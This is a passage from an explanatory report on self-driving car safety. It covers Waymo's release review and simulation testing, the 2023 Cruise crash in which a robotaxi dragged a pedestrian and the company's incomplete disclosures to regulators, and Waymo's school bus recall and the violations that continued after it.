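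Missing the target on one criterion does not automatically block a release. The 2023 paper states that a missed target delays approval, while the 2025 paper puts more weight on judging all twelve criteria together. The later paper adds that single events have blocked a deployment or restricted one already under way. There is a good case for using judgement, since nobody has a convincing formula for combining stranded cars, cyberattacks and injured cyclists. But judgement also gives managers room to excuse a bad result, especially when a launch is already late.

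The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude denser fog, start with part of the fleet, cap the total mileage, or allow fewer miles in a city where the software has a shorter track record. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a release has an unnoticed fault that causes an average of one collision every 500,000 miles. If the board limits the first stage to 50,000 miles, there is about a one in ten chance of a collision during that stage. A full fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have about eight collisions in the first week.

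The cap protects people, but it means that nine times out of ten the first stage would pass without a collision and the fault would reach the whole fleet. Waymo therefore also needs to watch for minor events, such as hard braking and near misses, during a staged release.

### The attentive reference driver

For collision avoidance testing, Waymo compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a computer model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. No real person drives like this all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away to check a mirror or adjust the heating.

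The model's response time depends on how quickly a surprising event unfolds:

*response time* = *a* + *b* × *ramp-up time*

The ramp-up time runs from the start of the surprising event to its end. A van that pulls out slowly has a longer ramp-up time than one that pulls out suddenly, so the model takes longer to respond to it. Researchers estimated the relationship between ramp-up time and response time from human drivers who were looking at the road when a conflict began.

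Waymo controls how hard its own benchmark is to beat. Lowering *a* makes the test harder, and Waymo uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. Small changes matter, because a car at 25 mph covers more than two metres in 0.2 seconds. The model has one advantage over any human, because the simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever has the best outcome.

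Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo used the test before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The team had a library of scenarios from suburban Chandler, Arizona, and looked for dangers that the new areas would add. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so the team used a closed track to stage scenes in which someone suddenly broke away from a crowd. In another scene, a pedestrian jumped from the back of a double-parked lorry.

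Most scenarios began with sensor recordings from scenes like these. Engineers could then change the position or speed of the other road users to make a collision more likely. They built scenes entirely in software when staging them would be too dangerous or impractical.

The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and nearly half involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo counted collisions and "serious injury events", in which the estimated probability of serious injury exceeded a threshold. The threshold was 5 per cent for collisions between vehicles, 10 per cent for most people outside a car and 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians. The software met the criterion for both collisions and serious injury events.

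Scoring each group separately prevents good results with cars from hiding poor results with pedestrians. But the test doesn't cover what happens after the first conflict. If the robotaxi brakes hard for a pedestrian and another car then hits the robotaxi from behind, that collision does not count.

### Fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested how the software would handle real fatal crashes from its area, which a library of general scenarios does not show. The team started with the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017 and kept 72 after dropping those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, unmapped roads or speed limits above 45 mph.

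An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. The firm did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them, so it had no reason to slant them.

The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software, in 91 simulations. Because the software obeys speed limits, it might reach the junction later than a speeding driver would have and miss the crash by luck. So the researchers adjusted its starting point to make the vehicles still collide if neither reacted. They assumed that the other road user would do nothing to avoid the crash, ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

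| Role of the driver the software replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict, for example by running a red light | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond to someone else | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

Another vehicle hit the car from behind in the three unchanged cases, and someone turned left across its path in the four less severe ones. The smallest improvement came in a crash with a motorcyclist, where the software cut the car's impact speed from 43 to 35 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 48 to 37 per cent.

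The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid crashes that began with a driver running a red light or leaving the lane. The sample also consists entirely of situations in which human drivers failed, so it leaves out situations that people handle safely every day but a robotaxi might not. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that these crashes may not represent the ones that a widely deployed ADS would have.

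Comparing the software with an attentive reference driver is a harder test than comparing it with people who crashed. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes. Waymo's software prevented 12 collisions, while the reference driver prevented ten, made five less severe and did not reduce the severity of the other. The software removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury and the reference driver 84 per cent. The lead of two collisions is small. The study also provides little evidence about Waymo's current software, because the company was already citing the reference driver's result in 2022, although the paper came out in April 2026.

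The comparison covers only the emergency. An earlier version of *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* explains that the reference driver starts from whatever the software was doing before the conflict. Suppose the software drives too fast past a row of parked vans and a child runs out. The reference driver starts at the same speed, so both may hit her, in which case the test records a tie.

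Kusano and colleagues report an example of how this complicates the results. A new release braked earlier and harder for crossing pedestrians than the previous one, which had braked lightly and passed close by them. The new release had more simulated collisions in those scenarios, but the change also affected when the reference driver began to react, and the release still met its criterion. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing. That may well have been right, since braking early for a pedestrian is usually sensible, but an outside reviewer would want to look closely at a decision to accept more simulated collisions with pedestrians.

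### When to believe a simulator

Simulated results are useful only if the simulated car behaves like the real one. Waymo's simulator runs the car's own perception, prediction and planning software and adds realistic computing delays. When engineers repeated the whole collision avoidance test about ten times with the same software, scores within each group rarely changed by more than 1.5 percentage points for collisions or 0.6 points for serious injury events.

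Repeatable results can still be wrong, so Waymo also checks the simulator against a test track. Before each launch of driverless service, it stages about 70 of the scenarios with a real car and soft dummies. The simulator must produce at least as many collisions as the track tests, and in most cases the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real car's position. Both rules are meant to make the simulator err on the side of caution.

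However, 70 scenarios are only about half a per cent of the full set. They also have to involve targets that a car can safely hit, such as dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, so they provide no direct check on collisions between vehicles, which make up more than half of the set. Comparing total collisions can also hide errors, because a false collision in one scenario can cancel out a real one that the simulator missed in another.

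Even a perfectly accurate simulator would test only the scenarios that engineers give it. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that a collision would otherwise have followed. The library of test scenarios had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of these, a vehicle unexpectedly left a parking space or driveway, which is an ordinary event. The team added the missing scenarios. The review supports using supervised driving to find gaps before the cars carry passengers, but it also shows how many scenarios a systematic search had missed.

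Developers have begun to use "world models", neural networks that generate driving scenes instead of calculating them from fixed rules. According to *WM-Cov* (2026), researchers mostly judge such simulators on qualities like visual realism and plausible movement. A scene can look realistic and still be a poor safety test. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) examines one particularly dangerous error, in which the other road user vanishes instead of colliding. Reviewers watched videos that models had generated from 100 scenes and recorded whether a collision occurred, with a separate category for videos in which the road user vanished. A developer whose simulator made this error would record a collision as a success.

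Ullrich and colleagues recommend returning to real roads gradually and correcting both the simulator and the driving system along the way. Waymo's supervised driving and staged releases broadly follow this pattern.

### Monitoring and outside checks

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the safety case after deployment by monitoring measurable indicators attached to its claims. Suppose a safety case includes the claim that the software misjudges a cyclist's speed in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, but the fleet's data show a rate of one in 2,000. The claim is then false even if no cyclist has been hurt, and the developer has to correct the system or the argument.

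Under its field safety criterion, Waymo compares its cars' performance on the road with the predictions behind the release, and uses the results to improve both the software and the review. Favarò and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it would take years to gain high confidence from outcomes such as collisions. Waymo's preventive process therefore depends as much on monitoring the cars well in use as on making good predictions before release.

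Other developers have published different parts of their process. Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries, has released the structure of its safety case as a tree of claims, the main ones being that its vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. The tree shows more clearly what Aurora thinks it has to prove, while Waymo's papers give more detail about how it approves a release. On a much smaller scale, *Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) describes how a research project decided to release prototypes for a demonstration. The project contracted a reviewer to examine its safety concept.

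Waymo's 2023 and 2025 papers describe internal reviewers and do not report an outside audit of the safety case. The firm that reconstructed the Chandler crashes was independent, but it supplied the inputs to one study and did not judge whether any release was safe. Waymo could let an outside auditor inspect the completed case, the numerical targets and the releases that missed them without publishing any of these. The audit would be most useful if the auditor could also choose new test scenarios, because a review limited to Waymo's own library would miss any scenarios the library lacks.

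## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

Waymo's collision avoidance test does not cover what a car does after the first conflict. In San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then made a serious crash worse by driving on with her underneath.

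The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to explain what the car did. Their reports, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, contain most of the public evidence. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from a law school centre, points out that Exponent often works for defendants and that Cruise redacted much of the technical report. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and reached harsher conclusions about the car.

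### The crash, second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The speed limit was 25 mph. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the pedestrian signal | 5.5 mph |
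| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocks her way | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her, and a front wheel then runs over her | 18.6 mph |
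| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to miss the woman. She landed in its lane at that moment, so a collision was almost certain, although quicker braking could have made it less severe.

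The robotaxi had an earlier warning, however. Its software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and nearly five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision between the two. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way. By a rough calculation, when the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 75 feet from where it would hit her and needed only about 21 feet to stop, so it could have waited a full second before braking and still missed her.

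Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Its comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and would then have needed more than a second to brake, so most would probably have hit the pedestrian.

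Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepts that the robotaxi could speed up towards a pedestrian because the car's prediction was so good, then excuses the car for reacting no better than a person. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds the woman spent in its lane, because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane in time. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California law that requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care when they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

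### Why the car drove on

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In some cases the car would make an emergency stop and stay put, and in others it would pull over into the outermost lane.

To locate the impact, the software used the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. The woman was lying so close to the bumper that the car's body hid her from the lidar, except for one raised leg bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, classed the frontal collision as a side collision and chose to pull over.

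The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had nowhere to pull over. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software kept looking for a place to stop. With a correct map, the car would presumably have stayed where it was. Koopman argues that the design should have been safe even with a faulty map, since map errors are inevitable.

The software had also stopped classifying the woman as a person, but according to Exponent this did not affect what it did after the impact. Cruise had programmed it to treat anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person, but the car still drove on after hitting her.

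No human had a chance to intervene. The car paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, and one later recalled seeing the woman on the bonnet and hearing the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over. A side camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them. Her body resisted the car's movement until a wheel slipped. The software classified the mismatch in wheel speeds as a vehicle fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

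### A fallback that was dangerous here

Pulling over was Cruise's minimal risk manoeuvre. It is usually sensible after a minor collision because it protects the car from traffic behind and leaves room for ambulances. Cruise also had reason to value it because officials and the press had criticised the company for cars that stalled and blocked streets.

Pulling over after a collision can maim someone who is under the car or caught on it. To pull over safely, the software has to locate everyone nearby, and it is least likely to do so just after a collision, when people may be lying in unusual positions too close for the sensors to detect. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has accounted for every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone who might be underneath, and should wait briefly for a remote assistant.

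The case for waiting is strong on a city street, because a half-minute delay is a small inconvenience to other drivers. It is weaker on a motorway, where a lorry might run into a stationary car. Engineers therefore have to analyse staying put, like other fallbacks, for each operational design domain.

### Should Cruise have found the hazard?

Koopman, citing the Quinn Emanuel report, notes that Cruise staff used terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" in internal exchanges after the crash to describe tracking a pedestrian through such an impact. They were partly right, because hardly anyone would have predicted this exact combination of a stopped pedestrian, an accelerating Nissan, a raised leg and a map error.

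But the hazard does not depend on that sequence. A pedestrian who trips or a cyclist who falls in front of a robotaxi could end up in the same position. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the fault in general terms, as one that could follow a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path. An STPA analyst who asked when a command to pull over would be unsafe should have thought of a person under the car. The engineers could then have made the car wait after any collision with what might be a person, without foreseeing the leg or the map error.

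Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. Koopman therefore treats it as a functional insufficiency, the kind of problem ISO 21448 covers. Testing for this kind of crash would have been harder than anticipating it, because a simulator would have to model how a body moves during an impact and how little of it the sensors can detect. The gap in Waymo's collision avoidance test suggests that Cruise was not the only company that paid too little attention to what happens after an impact.

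Driving experience alone would probably not have revealed the hazard. After three weeks of simulations and searches through old driving data, Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. Even at the highest rate in that range, Cruise had about a 60 per cent chance of driving that far without such a collision.

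Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He was right that such collisions are rare per mile, but a fleet of 5,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would cover a million miles a day and cause one every 10 to 100 days.

### What Cruise told regulators

An engineer worked out from the data that the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and posted this in a company chat at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise began briefing officials. In notes for the meeting with NHTSA, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue". But Cruise's staff did not raise it at any of that day's meetings. They planned to play a 45-second video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

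| Audience | What Cruise provided on 3 October | When the fuller account came |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that cut out, then a written report that omitted the dragging | Full video that afternoon; written account on 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video, with no mention of the dragging; the two sides dispute how much of it officials saw | Full video on 13 October |
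| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call that omitted the dragging | Full video on 19 October |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | The full video, which played properly | The same meeting, because officials asked about the movement |
| Reporters | A video without the dragging, and a statement that the car stopped immediately | *Forbes* reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician |

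Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting remembered playing the full video over a poor internet connection. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended at the car's first stop. A search of the presenter's computer did not show which account was right. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to play the full video, but considered the dispute irrelevant because the company should have told officials verbally that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

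NHTSA's crash-reporting order required a description of events before, during and after a crash. A paralegal drafted the first report, and Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director had to approve it. Cruise owed an update ten days after the crash. The paralegal filed it without legal review and reported that there was nothing new.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. It is hard to see why Cruise would send the full video to one agency the same day while hiding it from another. But Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and did not interview any regulators. Some employees also told the firm that, after the DMV meeting, a colleague had expressed relief that officials had not noticed the dragging. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors,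 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

### The suspension, the recall and the penalties

On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing with immediate effect. It did so mainly because it found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In its order on the testing permit, the department treated the omission as a danger in itself because it had hindered the department's ability to judge the cars. The department's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date but let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver.

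To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, prove that it had tested its changes, and show how it had improved its hazard analysis for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. A regulator could reasonably ask for a hazard analysis like this before issuing a permit.

Cruise stopped its driverless cars in other states two days later, and on 2 November it filed a recall of 950 driverless systems to update their collision detection software. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have stayed still after hitting the woman. The recall did not address the car's failure to slow down when the Nissan hit her.

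Cruise faced other consequences over the following year. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Vogt resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that the company paid the woman more than $8 million. Cruise had offered the utilities commission $75,000, but the commission settled on a penalty of $112,500.

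NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete crash reports. For at least two years, Cruise also had to report regularly on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise checked its earlier crash reports and found four more that lacked necessary details. All four described low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

The official penalties, including the payment to federal prosecutors, came to about $2.1 million, which GM could easily afford. Losing the permits cost far more, because Cruise could no longer earn fares in its home city. Cruise never restarted its driverless service. In December 2024 GM announced it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash was not the only reason.

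### How quickly regulators could act

The suspension shows that a regulator can react quickly when it controls a permit. The DMV ordered the cars off the road without having to prove a defect in court or wait for Cruise to issue a recall, and Cruise then had to show that they were fit to return. The DMV had this power because California already required a permit, although the permit process had not uncovered the fault.

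NHTSA had the full video on the afternoon after the crash, but it did not open an investigation until 16 October. It based the investigation on two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise kept its driverless cars running in the meantime. Its engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer had decided against it.

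The DMV might have acted up to three weeks earlier if Cruise had told it everything at their first meeting. The DMV instead learned of the dragging from another agency. This was partly luck, since city officials discovered the car's second movement only because the video played properly at their meeting. Even when the DMV asked for footage from nine cameras, Cruise first showed it a six-camera version that left out the clearest views of the movement.

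If companies had to hand over the complete recording of any injury crash within a day, they would be less able to choose what regulators see. Regulators would still need staff who could interpret the recording, and they would need the company's own data to work out why the car had moved.

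## Waymo's school bus recall and the violations that followed

Waymo's cars broke a well-known law by driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They did this in ordinary traffic, whereas the fault in Cruise's software caused harm only after a rare kind of collision. Waymo changed its software in November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but some cars continued to pass stopped buses. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked.

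| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release that introduced the fault; most cars get it around mid-September |
| 22 September | A Waymo car drives round a stopped school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo sends corrected software to its cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving at school hours |
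| 1 December | A Waymo car passes another stopped bus in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles |

### From a television report to a recall

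*Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures* (Wessling, 2025) reported that the Atlanta case became public when a local station, WXIA-TV, aired a video of it. The car, which had nobody inside to supervise it, had come out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then steered round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the extended stop arm on the other side.

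NHTSA had only one media report and no known injuries, but in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) it judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The news from Atlanta prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its stop-arm cameras, which record vehicles that pass a stopped bus, and the footage confirmed NHTSA's judgment. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the cameras had repeatedly recorded its cars passing stopped buses.

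Waymo also found cases through its own monitoring. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes one from 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and found a cause. On 30 October, an internal safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule. Every affected car had it by 17 November, a quick turnaround of eight weeks from the first known event.

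### Why the cars drove on

The cars detected the buses. According to Waymo, a car would stop, or begin to stop, and then set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This is normally sensible, because a robotaxi that blocks a bus delays everyone on board. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users meant to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting at a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way, breaking the law that protects bus passengers.

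No part had failed, and the older feature had not produced this behaviour until the prediction method changed. Engineers might not have foreseen that interaction, but a test could still have exposed the fault, as with the changing labels in the Tempe crash. The law was known, and one of the first things to check is whether the car leaves before the stop arm folds away. Waymo could have tested whether each new release stayed stopped for a bus that kept its arm out for a minute or more.

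Waymo did not say in the filing whether it had tested the August release in this way. Its library of scenarios may have lacked such a test, or the fault may have been too rare for the test to catch. A car that wrongly sets off in one encounter out of 500 would have an 82 per cent chance of completing 100 test encounters without a mistake. Gradual deployment did not catch the fault either, because most of the fleet already had the software by the time of Waymo's first known case.

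Waymo reported no collisions from this behaviour and said the cars' sensors could still detect people while passing a bus. That is a useful safeguard, but an incomplete one, because a stopped bus can hide a child. In January 2026, in a collision that didn't involve a school bus, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened a separate evaluation of the collision.

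### The 19 violations in Austin

In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers reported 19 violations in Austin since the school year began, an average of 1.5 a week. Five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district that it had updated its software. Some news reports have mistakenly given 19 as the number after the update.

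The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, three days before Waymo finished updating the fleet. Waymo had reassured the district on the day the rollout began, and the five violations that followed show that this was too early. They do not show that the fix failed, because those cars may still have been running the old software. In one of the five, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

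Waymo dated the first known event caused by the fault to 22 September, but Fox 7 Austin reported that the district had footage of violations going back to the first week of classes in August. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault, all from 25 September or later, which leaves out at least seven of Austin's 19 violations. Some of the seven may not have led to a citation that Waymo connected with the fault, but the earliest violations suggest that its cars mishandled school buses for more than one reason. If so, fixing one fault was unlikely to end the violations.

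### What happened after the fix

On 1 December, two weeks after the rollout ended, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that was loading students. The bus's red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, the district said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

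The best-documented later case has a different cause from the one in the recall. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was approaching a school bus from the opposite direction on a wide, undivided street. It was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives this sequence but does not yet name a probable cause.

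The November software could not have prevented this, because it changed how a car weighs blocking a bus against staying still and left unchanged how the car responds to a human's wrong answer. NHTSA had seen that remote assistance might matter, and nearly six weeks earlier it had asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the assistants' role and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus. The request did not oblige Waymo to change anything before the answer was due.

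NHTSA closed its evaluation in November 2026 and replaced it with the recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports the agency's statement that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the remedy.

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. Suppose, with invented figures, that NHTSA knew of 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the following 35 or so school weeks. Then 60 per cent came after the fix, although the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.9. Growth in the fleet or closer attention from school districts could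 also have raised the later number. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a news blog, points out that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the real figures are better or worse than these.

NHTSA could find a defect even if the rate of violations had fallen. Its statement shows that violations continued after Waymo reported the remedy complete.

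### Waymo's defence

In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". Bot Mutiny could not check this. There were roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so at the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30. It is practically impossible to get none by luck when 30 are expected. If Waymo's claim is true, either the cars had improved a good deal by then, or they were meeting fewer buses, or fewer violations were leading to citations.

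The last possibility is hard to dismiss, because a citation usually requires a camera on the bus and someone who reviews the footage. The Austin case came to light only because the district had both. Waymo's own logs would be better evidence, since its cars record every encounter whether or not anyone issues a citation. If the improvement came in the spring, it is evidence for whatever Waymo had changed by then rather than for the software it had called a remedy in November.

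When Waymo announced the recall, it also maintained that the fix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Human drivers set a low standard. Five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January, four before the Waymo moved off and one behind it. The Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

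Waymo's 19 violations are a tiny fraction of that total, but its cars are also a tiny share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison depends on how many stopped school buses each group met. Waymo can count its own encounters, and NHTSA asked for the figure for every car. Nobody has a comparable count for human drivers, though observers could estimate one by watching a sample of stops. Even if Waymo's cars broke the law less often per encounter, one could still object that a careful driver stops every time.

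The tickets themselves gave Waymo little reason to hurry. At $300 each, all 19 would have cost it $5,700.

### What would show that a software remedy works

Waymo reported "successful validation" of the fix in its recall filing but did not describe a test or give a result. The most obvious test is to replay the recorded incidents in simulation, where the old software should drive on and the new software should remain stopped. Any remedy should pass this test, but passing shows only that engineers have dealt with the cases they already know about. Uber's simulation of its fatal crash had the same weakness.

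Engineers can then vary the scene by keeping the arm out for several minutes, putting the bus on the far side of a wide road, sending other vehicles past it or using a bus on a special-needs route, like the one in another Austin incident on 14 January. They should also include the remote assistants in the tests, and deliberately give the car a wrong answer to see whether it acts on it. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, Waymo ran tests with Austin's school buses in December, when it had already declared the fleet corrected.

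Results from the road are the strongest evidence, but they take time to collect. If the fix had changed nothing and violations came at random, averaging 1.5 a school week, Austin would still have had a 22 per cent chance of a week with none (e^−1.5). Two weeks with none would have happened by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so the district needed at least two full school weeks without a violation before it could be reasonably confident that anything had changed. To show with the same confidence that the rate had dropped to a tenth, it would have needed 20 such weeks. A company that pools encounters from all its cities could reach an answer sooner.

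The violation on 1 December came within two weeks of the end of the rollout, a period that included Thanksgiving. Four days later, Waymo announced the recall and maintained that its fixes were sufficient, but the record from Austin did not justify that much confidence.

The choice of what to count matters as much as how long Waymo waits. If Waymo counts only cars that drove on to avoid blocking a bus, the fix could look perfect even while cars passed buses illegally for other reasons. A regulator should want the rate of all illegal passes per stopped bus, before and after the fix. NHTSA's December request covered most of the evidence needed to calculate this rate, including bus encounters, test results, performance measures, relevant design changes since March 2020 and video of each incident. Waymo faced penalties of up to about $139 million if it failed to answer. But NHTSA sent the request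 16 days after Waymo had finished updating its cars. The agency could ask for the same evidence as part of any recall fixed with software, and again a few months later.

The case partly supports the complaint that recall procedures are poorly suited to continuously updated software. Waymo owned every car and had updated all of them before it decided on a recall, so there were no outside owners to notify or dealers to supply. But the procedure did not delay the fix, and it gave the public a written account of the cause. A more serious mismatch is that a recall remedy counts as complete once every vehicle has it, while each new release that could affect the cars' behaviour around buses needs new evidence.

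### What an operating restriction would have cost

The Austin district did not want to wait for such evidence. In its November letter, it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo declined to keep its cars off the road during those hours and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. The district repeated its request in January. Atlanta's schools, which had counted nine violations since May 2025, urged their bus drivers to take extra care.

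The demand covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. If Waymo had 200 cars in Austin and each would have earned $25 an hour after running costs at those times, the restriction would have cost about $41,000 a day, or $204,000 a school week. At 1.5 violations a week, that is about $136,000 for each violation prevented. If a child is crossing in one violation out of 20, it is $2.7 million for each prevented violation that involved a crossing child, and in many of those the car would have seen the child and stopped. Some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally.

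On these invented figures, Waymo had an arguable case against the full demand but a much weaker case for doing nothing beyond the software update. If it had used the district's timetable to avoid only the streets where buses were due, and this had affected a tenth of its business in those hours, the cost would have fallen to about $20,000 a week.

Two recalls in 2026 show that Waymo can impose limits of this kind when it wants to.

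| | School buses | Flooded roads | Motorway roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
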